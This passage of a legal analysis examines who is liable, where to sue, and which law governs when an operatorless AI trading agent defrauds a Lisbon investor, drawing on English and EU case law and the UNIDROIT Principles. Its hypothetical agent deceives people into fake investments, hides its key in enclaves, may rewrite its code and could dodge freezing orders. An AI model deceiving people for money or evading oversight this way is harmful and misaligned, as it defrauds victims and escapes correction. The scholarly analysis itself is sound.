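Holding the importer or seller responsible works well for a toaster from an unknown factory, because somebody had to bring it into Europe and sell it. An AI agent can operate there without an importer or a warehouse. The person who turned an open-weight model into a trading agent might count as its manufacturer, but in the hardest cases nobody can find that person.

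The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to protect volunteers who share code. A hobbyist who publishes a model probably qualifies. A company has a weaker claim if it gives away a model's weights to attract paying customers for other services, or if its licence restricts how people may use the model.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not purely financial loss. It would apply far more easily to an agent that crashed a delivery drone into somebody's house than to one that talked somebody into a bad investment.

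One provision covers victims who find nobody liable, or find only defendants who are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states may compensate them through an existing scheme or a new one, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would help victims of operatorless agents more than any list of defendants would. But no state has to create one, and the provision applies only to damage from defective products.

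### Whether there is always somebody to blame

Legal scholars disagree about how far this search can go. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper argue that liability must ultimately fall on a human or a legal person such as a company. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), they reject both legal personality for AI and the idea that AI is merely a tool. Depending on how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is, they would impose ordinary liability for fault, impose liability without fault, or ban the system.

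Daniel Gervais and John Nay reach a similar position by way of intention. As Lee and colleagues explain, they point out that courts have never been able to look inside a defendant's mind. Judges infer intention from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds at all. A judge could therefore treat what an agent did as intentional and attribute it to its developer, deployer or user. Gervais and Nay suggest five things to consider:

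- how far the agent went beyond what a human told it to do;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal past obstacles;
- whether its designers meant it to win people's trust;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- the setting in which it works, including whether it deals with vulnerable people.

This would help in a fraud case, where the victim usually has to prove an intention to deceive. A person who released an agent and told it only to make money can truthfully say they never meant to cheat anybody in particular. The five factors still give a judge a way to treat the deception as intentional, though no court has adopted them as a test.

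Others think the search sometimes fails. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine a self-funding agent that harms someone years after its owner's death. They conclude that a legal system would find no responsible person, and suggest making the agent itself answerable, much as courts can arrest a ship whose owner is far away.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how three Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, classify AI systems using categories from medieval English law on animals. Owners were responsible for their dangerous dogs, but wolves had no owners, so people set out to eliminate them. The scholars compare highly risky AI systems with no accountable owner to wolves. Farrar's example, the July 2026 break-in at the platform Hugging Face, fits this category poorly because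 the agents were OpenAI's. Open models that thousands of people copy and alter are closer to foxes, which people tolerated although nobody controlled them. The creator of such a model might still be liable for extreme carelessness or for deliberately sharing a malicious model.

McCullagh finds a similar gap when a criminal hijacks an AI system. He argues that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct added to the risk, and that many victims will get nothing. He suggests that legislators consider liability without fault or compulsory insurance.

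Gervais and Nay's method only partly works for an agent with no token holders and an anonymous releaser. A judge can hold whoever released the agent responsible for the fraud, but the method doesn't identify that person, and a judgment against an unidentified person achieves little unless there is property to take. The method is weaker still if the agent has since rewritten its own code, or if the harm came from a copy that no human knew about, because calling the fraud the releaser's intentional act then looks more and more like a fiction.

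Allen and Gamper's claim is about where the law should place responsibility, while Leibo and colleagues predict that nobody will be there to bear it, so both could be right. The practical disagreement is about whether somebody more remote should pay when the releaser can't be found. Model developers and hosting companies are identifiable and have money and insurers, and the threat of liability might make them more careful. But they would be paying for frauds they often couldn't detect or stop, and small developers might stop publishing models. McCullagh's insurance proposal raises the same question, since somebody identifiable has to buy the policy.

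### Who is left in the Lisbon case

The DAO cases do not help the woman in Lisbon on the facts she knows, because her agent has no token holders and an association or partnership requires at least two people. They would help if she learned that several people had built the agent together and were sharing its profits.

The person who released the agent is the one most clearly to blame, but nobody knows who she is. Releasing an agent that could trade and persuade, with no way to stop it, looks careless at best. If she designed it to sell fake investments, it is fraud.

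The developer of the weights is identifiable, but the claimant has little basis for a claim against it unless she can show that releasing them was reckless. Product liability is unlikely to help her. The agent may have reached the market too early for the new Directive to apply, and the developer may be able to rely on the open-source exemption. A more basic obstacle is that her loss is probably purely financial, since her tokens are undamaged and someone else has them.

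The owners of the machines in Germany, Singapore and Texas can't see into the enclaves, but once she tells them which ones the agent is using, they can no longer say they don't know about it. If they keep taking its money, they become much easier to blame for what it does next, although this would help later victims more than her.

Circle can freeze USDC, but that doesn't make it responsible for every fraud committed with the token. She has more to gain from asking Circle to freeze the remaining 120,000 USDC than from suing it for the 200,000.

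## Finding a court and the law that governs the harm

The woman in Lisbon still doesn't know who released the agent. Fraud victims often don't know who defrauded them, and judges in England and the EU have found ways to let them start a case anyway. It is much less certain that such a case can end in a valid judgment. Those judges also assumed that the fraudster was human.

### Suing someone without a name

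The Law Commission's *Digital assets and (electronic) trade documents in private international law* (2025) counts 22 English cases about crypto tokens since 2019. In most of them, a stranger met the victim online and persuaded her to send tokens to a blockchain address, supposedly as an investment. An investigator then traced the tokens through successive addresses to a business with a name and an office, usually an exchange. The exchange had done nothing wrong, but it might know its customer's identity and might still hold the tokens.

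The victim mainly wants an order against the exchange. English judges have traditionally made such orders only in support of a claim against a wrongdoer, so her lawyers sue the fraudsters as "persons unknown". The Law Commission calls these "placeholder" claims because the victim is not yet seeking a trial. The lawyers also need permission to serve a defendant abroad. They must show that the claim fits a "gateway" (a listed link with England, such as damage suffered there), that it raises a serious issue, and that England is a suitable place for the trial. Judges have applied the gateways generously, understandably, since they hear only one side and the tokens may move again at any moment.

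The main limit on suing an unidentified defendant comes from *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance Co Ltd* (2019), in which the UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to let Bianca Cameron sue an unidentified hit-and-run driver. In 2013 the driver of a Nissan Micra hit her car and drove off, and the Micra's registered keeper refused to identify him. The insurer had to pay only if she first won a judgment against the driver, so she asked to sue "the person unknown" who had been driving the Micra that day.

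Lord Sumption distinguished two kinds of nameless defendant. Squatters are anonymous but identifiable, because anyone can go to the building and find them. Nobody can find a hit-and-run driver that way, and describing what he did doesn't identify him. "It cannot be enough that the wrongdoer himself knows who he is," Lord Sumption wrote. An English court gains power over a defendant when the claimant serves the claim on him, and she can't do that unless she can identify him. The ruling was less harsh than it sounds, because British insurers pay for a fund that compensates victims of untraced drivers. The fund dealt with 17,700 such applications in 2017, but victims of a fraudulent agent have no equivalent.

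High Court judges have since disagreed about what *Cameron* means for crypto fraud. In *Boonyaem* (2023), Richard Salter refused to give final judgment against fraudsters who were still unidentified after a disclosure order had produced nothing useful. In *Mooij* (2024), Judge Russen gave judgment. The claimant had already sent the court papers to the fraudsters' wallets, and he reasoned that people who have been served can't belong to Lord Sumption's class of people who can't be served. He accepted that the judgment might be impossible to enforce but didn't think this a reason to refuse it. The Law Commission prefers *Boonyaem*, and its argument is convincing. Sending court papers to a wallet doesn't identify the person who controls it, just as leaving a claim form near the scene of an accident doesn't identify a hit-and-run driver.

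An operatorless agent fits neither of Lord Sumption's categories. Its wallet is as easy to find as a squatted house, and anyone can send something to it, but there may be no person controlling it. A claim against "the persons controlling the wallet" would then have no defendant. A claim against "the person who released the agent" has a defendant, but the claimant can describe that person only by a past act, as with the driver of the Micra. On the reasoning in *Cameron*, neither claim should end in a final judgment. Either could still start a case, because at that stage the claimant can truthfully say she is looking for a person. The orders she gets against exchanges and other third parties during the case may be the only useful result.

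### A defendant with no known address in the EU

Under the EU's rules on jurisdiction, known as Brussels I, a claimant normally sues in the defendant's home country but can also bring a tort claim in the place where the harmful event occurred. The tort rule covers defendants who live in the EU, though, and for most others each country applies its own rules. A court therefore apparently has to know where the defendant lives before it can tell which rules to use.

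The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has dealt with this problem twice. In *Hypoteční banka* (2011), a Czech bank sued a borrower who had given up his home, although his mortgage contract required him to report any change of address. The CJEU ruled that the courts of his last known home could hear the case, as quoted in Dispute Resolution Germany. This ruling doesn't help when an agent's releaser has never had a known home.

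The CJEU's *G v Cornelius de Visser* (2012) is more useful. A woman who had posed for photographs in Germany sued de Visser after pictures of her partly naked appeared on his website. Letters to his two Dutch addresses came back, and the Dutch consulate in Munich reported that he was in none of the Netherlands' population registers. The CJEU held that a court may use the EU tort rule unless it has "firm evidence" that the defendant lives outside the EU. The court may also give judgment in his absence after public notice, in this case about a month on a German court's noticeboard, but only once it is satisfied that the search for him was diligent and in good faith.

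The CJEU reasoned that a defendant who missed the notice can still object when somebody tries to enforce the judgment in another member state, whereas a claimant who can't start a case has no remedy at all. Partly for the same reason, the court held that such a judgment cannot become a European Enforcement Order, a certificate that prevents the defendant from opposing recognition abroad.

This is more generous to victims than *Cameron*, but the CJEU framed its answer around a defendant like de Visser, who was named and was probably an EU citizen. Whoever released an agent could come from anywhere. If the EU tort rule doesn't apply, the claimant depends on national law. Some member states recognize a "forum of necessity", which lets a court hear a case that the claimant can't reasonably bring anywhere else. Most of these states require some link with the country, and the claimant's residence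 can be enough. But according to the Law Commission, the forum of necessity arises mainly in human rights and family law and is uncommon in commercial cases.

### Sending court papers to a wallet

A claimant who knows only a wallet address can send the court papers there. Her lawyers create a non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain token with its own identification number, put a link to the papers in it and transfer it to the wallet. In *D'Aloia* (2022), an English judge allowed service by NFT as well as email on the people behind a fake investment website, because he thought the NFT would make them more likely to learn of the case. In *Osbourne* (2023), a judge allowed service by NFT alone, because the claimant had no other way to reach whoever had taken two NFTs from her wallet.

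The ledger proves that the token arrived and when, but not that anyone opened it, that the address is still in use, or even that the address ever belonged to the defendant. *Cameron* requires a method that can reasonably be expected to bring the case to the defendant's attention. Later events, such as the forum post about the lawsuit in the Ooki case, may be better evidence of notice.

With an ordinary thief, a click on the link or a sudden transfer of the tokens would suggest that somebody had read the papers. It would be much weaker evidence with an operatorless agent, because software can open links and move money. The agent might even summarize the claim accurately, but notice is meant to give a person the chance to come to court and answer. A releaser who has cut all her ties to the agent would not learn of the claim from a token sent to its wallet. A message to the account from which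 she first published the agent would be more likely to reach her.

Serving papers abroad is also sensitive because it is an exercise of state power. In Switzerland, anyone who does it outside official channels can face up to three years in prison. In *Tai Mo Shan* (2024), lawyers argued that service by NFT takes place on the blockchain and therefore not in any particular country. Judge Pelling was unpersuaded, since a defendant who opens the token must be in some country. If the agent has no operator, nobody opens the token in any country, but nobody receives notice either.

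The main treaty on service abroad, the 1965 Hague Service Convention, doesn't apply if the defendant's address is unknown, as the CJEU noted in *de Visser*. The claimant then doesn't have to use the Convention's official channels, but the defendant loses the protection it gives against judgments made in his absence. The judge has to decide what counts as fair notice, and courts elsewhere may disagree. The Law Commission says it "remains to be seen" whether they will accept service by NFT.

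### An information order before there is a defendant

English courts can order innocent third parties to help a fraud victim. A *Norwich Pharmacal* order makes someone who got mixed up in the wrongdoing identify the wrongdoer. A *Bankers Trust* order makes a bank or similar business reveal what happened to the victim's money. If the business is abroad, the victim normally has to say that she has started a case in England or intends to start one, depending on what she learns. Many crypto victims can't honestly say this, because they need the information to find out whom to sue and where.

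The Law Commission therefore proposed a free-standing information order, with no defendant and no fully worked-out claim. It would be for cases involving crypto tokens or distributed ledgers, and the court could make the order only if the applicant passed four tests:

- She must show that there has clearly been wrongdoing and that she has a potential case "more than barely capable of serious argument". She need not have a better than even chance of winning.
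- The information must be necessary for her to sue or to seek "other legitimate redress".
- There must be no other court where she could reasonably apply.
- She must have a connection with England and Wales, such as living there or being a national.

The Law Commission was mainly thinking of exchanges, which a court could order to hand over a customer's identity checks or say where tokens went next. With an AI agent, the obvious targets would also include the companies that rent it machines. An order could require them to disclose their account and payment records and any later messages about the agent, but not the contents of the enclaves.

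The proposal is unusual because the business receiving the order might have no link with England. The Law Commission acknowledges that such an order could be hard to enforce. In *Motorola v Uzan* (2003), the Court of Appeal warned English courts against acting as an "international policeman" where they couldn't punish disobedience. In *Boonyaem*, two defendants had ignored disclosure orders, and the judge repeated them "in the hope (rather than the expectation)" that they would comply. A large exchange with business in London has more reason to obey than an anonymous fraudster, but a small hosting company in Singapore may ignore the order.

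Another worry was that the order would bypass the Hague Evidence Convention, under which courts ask each other for help gathering evidence abroad. The Law Commission answers that the UK legislation implementing this treaty covers cases already begun or contemplated in a particular court, whereas these victims don't yet know whether they will sue, or where. The consultation closed in September 2025, and the Law Commission planned to publish its final report in 2026.

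This order would suit a case where the agent has no operator better than a claim against persons unknown, since it doesn't depend on a defendant existing. The words "other legitimate redress" would probably also cover a victim who learns that nobody is behind the agent and turns to the stablecoin issuer instead. But the woman in Lisbon couldn't get the order unless she had some connection with England. Even an English victim could fail the third test if courts in Germany, Singapore or Texas were willing to order the hosts there to disclose the same records.

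### Suing a thing instead of a person

In some cases the court doesn't need a personal defendant. A supplier who hasn't been paid for a ship's fuel can often bring an action *in rem* (against the thing) in an English or American court. An officer arrests the ship in port, and the owner usually appears and offers security to get it back. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds.

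American trademark law has a similar procedure for domain names. A trademark owner who can't find the registrant of an infringing domain name after a diligent search can sue the domain name itself. The case goes to a court in the district where the registrar or registry is, which can cancel or transfer the name but can't award damages.

This form of action suits an agent with no operator because the court's power comes from its control of the property. The seizure also serves as notice, since it gives anyone with an interest in the property a reason to come forward, and the case can continue if nobody does. Leibo and colleagues had ship arrest in mind when they suggested making agents themselves answerable. A claimant can recover only what the property is worth, but a larger judgment would be of little use if there is nobody to pay the rest.

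However, the court must have the property within its reach. A ship's location is easy to establish, but judges have struggled to say where a token is. Several English judges have placed it at the home of its owner, the victim. That makes it easy for the victim to sue at home but gives the court no hold on the tokens, because the victim no longer controls them. The Law Commission would instead look for the place where somebody has practical control of the tokens when the case begins.

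The Law Commission uses *Tai Mo Shan* to show how the two approaches conflict. The claimant, a company registered in the Cayman Islands and managed from New York, lost tokens to unknown hackers. It traced the tokens to a wallet on a decentralized finance application run by an English company, Oazo Apps, which had the technical ability to seize them. An English judge ordered Oazo to do so, and it in effect hacked the wallet and sent the tokens to one controlled by the claimant's English lawyers. A New York court then declared who owned the tokens, and the claimant asked the English court to enforce that ruling. Judge Pelling treated the tokens as having been in New York when the hackers took them, because the claimant's management was there, and as being in England when he ruled, because the lawyers who controlled them were there.

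The Law Commission rightly calls these two answers inconsistent. The second is more useful for an agent with no operator, because the English court could reach the tokens once it found a company in England that could move them. A court cannot reach an agent's assets if no such company or person exists.

A claimant also needs a legal ground for suing the property itself. Maritime law specifies which debts and accidents allow a claimant to arrest a ship, and the American statute covers only domain names. Neither makes a wallet liable for frauds committed by the software that uses it. Without new legislation, a victim would probably have to argue that the tokens in the wallet are hers, which would turn her case into a dispute about ownership.

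### Which law applies when the wrongdoer is missing

If a court does take the case, it must decide which law governs the harm. A victim who accepted an investment offer might claim breach of contract, but deceit, a tort, is the more natural category unless a person emerges on whose behalf the agent made the offer. A contract needs another party, and software can't be one.

Courts in the EU choose the law for most torts under the Rome II Regulation. Under Article 4(1), they apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the wrongdoer acted or where indirect consequences were felt. The court therefore doesn't need to know where whoever released the agent lives, or to choose among the countries where the agent's machines are located. England kept the Regulation in its own law after the UK left the EU.

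Under one exception, if the victim and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law normally applies, even if the damage occurred elsewhere. A judge can't use this exception while the defendant is unknown. If the person who released the agent is identified partway through a case and lives in the same country as one of the victims, the governing law could change for that victim alone.

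As the blog Conflict of Laws explains, the EU's directive on electronic commerce might have let De Visser avoid the law of the place of harm if that law was stricter than the law of the country where he was established. But the CJEU held that this protection depends on identifying that country, so somebody who hides where he operates can't rely on it.

A missing deployer therefore doesn't by itself prevent a judge from determining which law governs a tort, though the judge must still find someone who owes compensation under that law. The harder problem is deciding where the damage occurred.

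### Where money disappears from a self-held wallet

A purely financial loss is much harder to locate than a physical injury, and the CJEU has been wary of simply choosing the victim's home. Its main cases are about jurisdiction, but it reads the two regulations consistently. In *Kronhofer* (2004), it held that damage doesn't occur where an investor lives merely because he feels the loss there. In *Kolassa* (2015), it accepted the investor's home because he had lost the money directly from an account at a bank there. In *Löber* (2018), it accepted Austria for an investor who lived there, had dealt only with Austrian banks and had bought on the Austrian market. The issuer had also notified the Austrian regulator of the prospectus.

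When a trading agent harms someone who holds her own wallet, no bank handled the transfer, there was no national market, and the agent is unlikely to have notified a regulator. The only remaining links to a country are the victim herself and what she was doing at the time. English judges have faced the same difficulty when deciding jurisdiction under the tort gateway, and the Law Commission found that they had used several different tests. A judge applying Rome II to decide the governing law has much the same tests to choose from.

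| Where the judge placed the loss | English case | For a Lisbon resident deceived on holiday in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the victim was when she lost the tokens | *Ion Science* | Spain |
| Where the victim lives or does business | *Lubin Betancourt Reyes*, *Jones* | Portugal |
| Where the tokens were, meaning their owner's home | *Fetch.ai*, *D'Aloia* | Portugal |
| Where the victim would have used the tokens | *Tulip Trading* | Probably Portugal |
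| Where she had the bank account that paid for the tokens, and her home | *AA* | Portugal, if she also banked there |

The Law Commission favours the first test. Because a rule about where damage occurred concerns an event, the judge should ask where the victim was at the time, even if she was there by chance. The Commission also warns judges against using the owner's home, a test taken from property law, where the aim is to find somebody who can hand over the asset. This reasoning is logical, but the test gives the holidaymaker a governing law that nobody would have predicted, and *Kronhofer* makes her home a doubtful alternative unless other facts also connect the case to it.

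A defendant could argue that the loss occurred everywhere, because the victim could have used her tokens from any computer. The defendants in *Tulip Trading* made this argument, and the judge rejected it without much explanation. The CJEU faced a similar problem in *Besix* (2002), which concerned a company's promise not to compete that applied in every country. The court did not let the claimant sue wherever it liked and required it to use the defendant's home court. The legal scholar Tobias Lutzi proposes the same solution for online torts. This is sensible when the defendant is a company with a head office, but an agent with no operator has no home court.

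Rome II also becomes awkward when victims are in many states. Suppose the agent deceives 500 people in 30 countries with the same message. If each loss occurs where the victim was, 30 laws apply to one fraud. Most will treat lying for money as wrong, but they may well differ on whether someone who carelessly released the agent must pay for purely financial losses, and on how long victims have to sue. Alex Mills, another legal scholar, describes a similar problem with internet defamation, where one post can bring a person under many laws at once. He questions whether rules based on territory are still legitimate in such cases.

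Rome II contains an escape clause for a tort that is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country. A judge could use it to bring all the claims under a single law if the fraud had a centre, such as a company's headquarters, but an agent with machines in three countries and victims in 30 has no obvious centre. The EU's rule that the first court to take a case has priority doesn't help either, because it applies only when the same parties are litigating the same claim.

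### The Lisbon case in a Portuguese court

The woman lives in Lisbon and was there when she sent the 200,000 USDC, so a Portuguese judge would probably place the damage in Portugal. Because of *Kronhofer*, though, her lawyer shouldn't rely on her home address alone. Proof that she bought the USDC with money from a Portuguese bank account would help, as would messages showing that the agent was looking for customers in Portugal. A finding that the damage occurred in Portugal would support both the court's jurisdiction under the EU tort rule and applying Portuguese law.

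The court would expect her to have searched for the releaser first. Her checks for a hidden operator would count, but she should also look for the account from which somebody first published the agent. If she found nobody, *de Visser* would give her a good argument for service by public notice. The European Court of Human Rights accepted public notice in a Portuguese case, *Nunes Dias* (2003), provided that the court properly protects the rights of those affected. It would be cheap to send the papers to the agent's wallet as an NFT too, but she should ask for any freezing order first, in case the agent reads them and moves the money.

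The weakest point in her case is that she can't name the defendant. The CJEU leaves such questions of procedure largely to each member state, and *de Visser* doesn't establish that a court may give judgment against somebody known only as the releaser of a program. If the Portuguese court did so, the releaser could later oppose the judgment in other EU countries by arguing that they had never heard of the case.

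An action against the agent's assets would avoid this difficulty, but Portugal is a poor place to bring one because nobody there can move the tokens. An American court is the better choice for the 120,000 USDC, because it could give orders to Circle. Courts in Germany, Singapore and Texas could seize the machines the agent runs on, but that would not move the 100 ether.

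## Finding the law that governs the agent's assets

The 120,000 USDC and 100 ether in the agent's wallet are worth more to the woman in Lisbon than a judgment against a releaser nobody can find. To claim them, she must show that she owns them, and a court must first decide which country's law determines ownership.

Differences between national laws cause more trouble in property than in tort. If the agent cheats people in 30 countries, judges can apply 30 laws and award each victim different compensation, but they can't award the same token to two owners. A choice of law rule for property should therefore give the same answer whoever is suing.

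### Why ownership follows the place of the thing

For ordinary objects, location supplies that single answer. In *Winkworth v Christie* (1980), thieves stole a collection of Japanese carvings in England and took it to Italy, where a man bought it. He later sent the carvings to London for auction, and the original owner claimed them. The English judge held that Italian law decided whether the buyer had become the owner, because the carvings were in Italy when he bought them. The choice mattered because Italian law protects innocent buyers of stolen goods much better than English law does.

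The rule can be hard on victims of theft, but a buyer can see where a thing is and needs to check only one country's law before paying. The courts of that country can also usually seize the thing.

A token has no single location, because every node holds the same copy of the ledger that records it. A buyer who looks up the token finds a ledger address, which does not identify a country.

Legislators have mostly replaced the token's location with something a buyer can look up, such as the law specified in the token or its issuer's seat. Judges in countries without such legislation still look for a location, and have usually placed the token where some person lives. An agent that nobody controls causes problems for both approaches, but far more for the judges' approach.

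### The UNIDROIT waterfall

UNIDROIT adopted its Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law on 10 May 2023. They are recommendations to legislators, so a judge applies them only if the judge's own state has enacted them. *UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law Adopted*, a commentary published by the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), sets out the final text of Principle 5, on choice of law. This principle is a waterfall rule, meaning the judge tries a list of connecting factors in order and stops at the first that applies.

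The judge first checks whether the token expressly names a state's law. If it does, that law governs proprietary issues. The name can also appear outside the code, in records associated with the token, if people dealing with the token can readily read them.

If the token doesn't specify a governing law, the judge looks for one in the system that records the token. A commercial ledger with an operator might well have a rulebook with a governing law clause, but a public blockchain probably won't.

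Lawyers have long been wary of letting anyone choose the law that governs property, because ownership binds people who took no part in the choice. Principle 5 addresses this by treating everyone who transfers, acquires or otherwise deals with a token as consenting to its law. The same law covers all tokens of the same description, so one holder can't opt out. An agent isn't a person and can't consent, but this probably doesn't matter, since the token's law applies because it is specified in the token. The woman in Lisbon is bound because she is a person and acquired her tokens as one.

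An agent could still influence which law applies by swapping the USDC it took for a token whose terms specify a law more favorable to fraudsters. It could even issue that token itself, as agents on Spore.fun issued tokens to pay for their computing. It can't rewrite the terms of the USDC, though, and under Principle 5 a later change in the law governing a token doesn't affect rights that someone already has.

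If neither the token nor the system names a law, the judge applies the law of the state where the issuer has its statutory seat (the seat named in its founding documents). The issuer must be a legal person that put the tokens "in the stream of commerce for value", and the public must readily be able to find its name, its seat and the fact that it issued them. As EAPIL points out, this excludes anyone who gives tokens away in an airdrop (a free distribution to many wallets) and anyone who doesn't disclose a seat. It also excludes an agent that issues its own token, because the agent isn't a legal person.

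If none of these applies to a token, each state chooses between two last-resort rules. If Portugal enacted Option A, it would list provisions of Portuguese law for judges to apply to tokens. A judge would fill any gaps with whichever UNIDROIT Principles Portugal had also listed, and any remaining gaps with the law that Portugal's ordinary choice of law rules select. Under Option B, there is no list of Portuguese provisions, so the judge starts with the listed Principles.

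EAPIL considers this a simple solution, because the judge stops searching for the right country and applies rules the forum state has picked. It is more worried about the final fallback, because the Principles contain no guidance on states' ordinary choice of law rules, which may differ between states.

### What the Principles leave unanswered

The Principles' limited coverage makes this worry more serious. They cover matters such as custody, security for loans, and innocent buyers of tokens. UNIDROIT explains that the rest is for "other law", which includes procedure, enforcement, insolvency, regulation, and the parts of private law that the Principles don't address, such as whether somebody has a property right in a token.

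If a judge applies Option B to a token with no named law and no issuer, the Principles would help the judge decide whether an innocent buyer could keep the token free of the Lisbon woman's claim. But they don't determine whether a person tricked into sending a token still owns it, which is what she needs to know. The judge then has to fall back on the forum's ordinary choice of law rules. For property, those rules usually lead to the law of the place where the thing is, which is the rule that has already failed.

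Option A avoids the circularity if the legislator lists a provision that answers the question. But two states that choose Option A can list provisions that give the same token to different people.

### Why the issuer was added

The waterfall was originally shorter. HCCH (2023), a paper by the Hague Conference on Private International Law, reproduces the January 2023 draft, in which a judge who found no law in the token or the system went straight to the two options.

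EAPIL's *Private International Law in the Proposal by the UNIDROIT Working Group* (2023) accepted the idea of a choice of law for property, which an earlier Hague treaty on securities held through banks and brokers had already allowed in a limited form. But it objected that virtually no existing token or system names a governing law, which it attributed to hostility to the state among the technology's inventors. It expected such choices to remain "as rare as hen's teeth". On this view, nearly every case would fall to the draft's last-resort rule rather than its main one.

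EAPIL's *Position Paper* (2023) noted that a judge who reached the last resort could end up applying the Principles themselves, which are not the law of any state. This was a further weakness because courts are used to choosing between complete legal systems, and the Principles are a short text that covers selected issues.

The association's working group, whose members included Matthias Lehmann, proposed the issuer's seat as an additional connecting factor, and UNIDROIT adopted it in a weakened form. Lehmann's broader aim is a uniform rule for all countries, built from the best parts of the national rules before they diverge further. The issuer's seat is a good candidate because it is easy to look up, it stays the same when a token changes hands, and the only company able to obey a court order about the token is often based there. But it can't determine the law for bitcoin or ether, which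 have no issuer and which a well-designed agent would choose to hold over issued tokens.

### The District of Columbia as a default home

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law that US states enact one by one. Its section 12-107 covers "controllable electronic records", a category that includes most crypto tokens. EAPIL notes that Principle 5 closely resembles this section. A judge first checks the token or an associated document, and then the system's rules, for a statement that a particular jurisdiction is the token's jurisdiction for UCC purposes. If there is none, the judge checks the same places in the same order for an ordinary governing law clause.

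If those searches fail, the token's jurisdiction is the District of Columbia, even if neither the parties nor the token has any connection with it. If the District has not enacted the new rules, judges must proceed as if it had.

The UCC's default to the District of Columbia is arbitrary and does not follow Savigny's method, since bitcoin has no natural seat in Washington. But a buyer can rely on it, and a judge never has to return to the place of the thing. The issuer is also irrelevant under the UCC. If a well-known company in Paris issued a token whose terms named no law, the token's jurisdiction would be the District of Columbia under the UCC and France under Principle 5.

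The American rule has two limits that matter to a fraud victim. It binds only courts in places that have enacted it, so a Portuguese judge can ignore it. It also governs only the matters this part of the UCC covers, chiefly what counts as control and when a buyer takes a token free of other people's claims. A buyer does so by obtaining control in good faith, for value and without notice of the claim. Other law determines whether somebody acquired a right in the token at all. The District's law could therefore determine whether the woman in Lisbon can recover ether from an innocent buyer, but an American judge would have to look elsewhere to decide whether she lost ownership when she was deceived.

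### National rules that depend on an issuer or a register

European states that legislated early wrote narrower rules, mostly with securities in mind. Switzerland's rule applies to tokens that represent a claim or a membership right, such as a bond or a share. A judge applies the law named in the token or, if none is named, the law of the issuer's registered office. The rule doesn't cover ether, because ether doesn't represent a claim against anyone.

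Germany's rule for electronic securities applies the law of the state that supervises the registrar, the entity that keeps the register. If no state supervises the registrar, the law of the registrar's seat applies, or the law of the issuer's seat if the registrar's can't be determined. This is sensible for a bond, because a supervised registrar can correct the record when a court orders it to, but a public blockchain has no registrar.

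Liechtenstein went further than either by passing a law for tokens in general. The law's property rules apply if a service provider based in Liechtenstein created or issued the token, or if the parties expressly choose them. In both cases, the law treats the token as located in Liechtenstein. But it determines only when Liechtenstein's own rules apply, so a judge there has to find the governing law for any other token by other means.

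These rules work well for tokens with a recognizable business behind them. But they would be little help to a judge in Zurich, Frankfurt or Vaduz deciding who owns an agent's ether.

### Placing a token where a person lives

Without a statute to apply, judges have devised their own rules for where a token is located. In *Ion Science* (2020), an English judge accepted, at an urgent hearing with only the victims represented, that a token is located where its owner is domiciled. In *Tulip Trading* (2022), another English judge preferred the owner's residence. Under the domicile test, Tulip's bitcoin might have been located in the Seychelles, but the judge located it in England because Tulip's managers ran the company from there.

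Using the owner's home as the connecting factor is circular when the dispute is about who the owner is. When the woman in Lisbon and a victim in Brazil both claim the same USDC, the tokens are in Portugal if she owns them and in Brazil if he does. Each claimant can argue for their own country's law by assuming that they own the tokens. Nobody notices this problem at an early hearing with only one side present, but it would be hard to miss at a trial between two victims.

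The High Court of Singapore chose a better test in *Cheong Jun Yoong v Three Arrows Capital* (2024), locating crypto tokens at the residence of whoever controlled them through the private key. Cheong had run an investment portfolio using the accounts and staff of Three Arrows, a cryptocurrency hedge fund that collapsed in 2022. He said its tokens belonged to him and his investors, but the fund's liquidators said they were available to its creditors. The court's test avoids circularity because a judge can establish who has the key to the tokens without first deciding who is entitled to them.

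The test has drawbacks even in ordinary cases. A thief can move to a country with convenient laws, and several people in different countries may each hold a part of the key. And the test doesn't work at all if nobody is in control.

### A key that no person holds

The UNIDROIT Principles contain a careful definition of control. A person controls a token if the token or its system gives that person:

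- the exclusive ability to prevent others from obtaining substantially all of its benefit;
- the ability to obtain substantially all of that benefit;
- the exclusive ability to transfer these abilities to somebody else.

The person must also be able to identify themselves as having these abilities, for instance with a key. They don't lose control merely because they have agreed to share it or because the system is programmed to restrict what they can do.

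The agent's software can do everything on this list. It can spend the ether, refuse to spend it or send it to another wallet. But it doesn't have control as the Principles define it, because it isn't a person. No one else involved has control either. The releaser kept no key, and neither the machines' owners nor the enclaves' manufacturer can read the key sealed inside the enclaves. Circle can freeze the USDC, but this doesn't let it benefit from the tokens' value, and it can't freeze the ether.

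Property law still covers the tokens even though no one controls them. The Principles define a digital asset as an electronic record that is *capable* of being subject to control. Ether meets this definition, and the next person to receive the agent's ether will control it in the ordinary way. The agent can therefore hold valuable property that several people may be entitled to, even though that property has no location under the Singapore test.

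The location of the machines would be a poor substitute for the location of a controller. The agent runs in Germany, Singapore and Texas, its key may be in all three enclaves at once, and it could rent a fourth machine in Brazil tomorrow. A buyer couldn't tell from the ledger where the key is. If somebody broke into an enclave and copied the key, the tokens would gain a controller and, oddly, be located at the hacker's home.

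The test still works for events before the agent had the tokens. The woman lived in Lisbon and held the key until she sent her 200,000 USDC. A judge who looks at the moment of the transfer, as the judge in *Winkworth* did with the sale in Italy, can place the USDC in Portugal and apply Portuguese law to decide whether her mistake means she still owns it. But if the agent then swaps some of the USDC for ether, or mixes it with a second victim's tokens, the judge needs a location at a time when the tokens had no controller whose location the judge could use.

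All this assumes that there is no controller, and judges will need technical help to decide whether that is true. *UKJT Report on Control of Digital Assets published*, a notice by the London barristers' chambers 3VB, describes a guide that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued on 19 March 2026. A panel of lawyers and technologists led by Sir Antony Zacaroli produced the guide. It explains the technology to judges without a technical background and covers direct, shared, delegated and layered control, as well as control through smart contracts.

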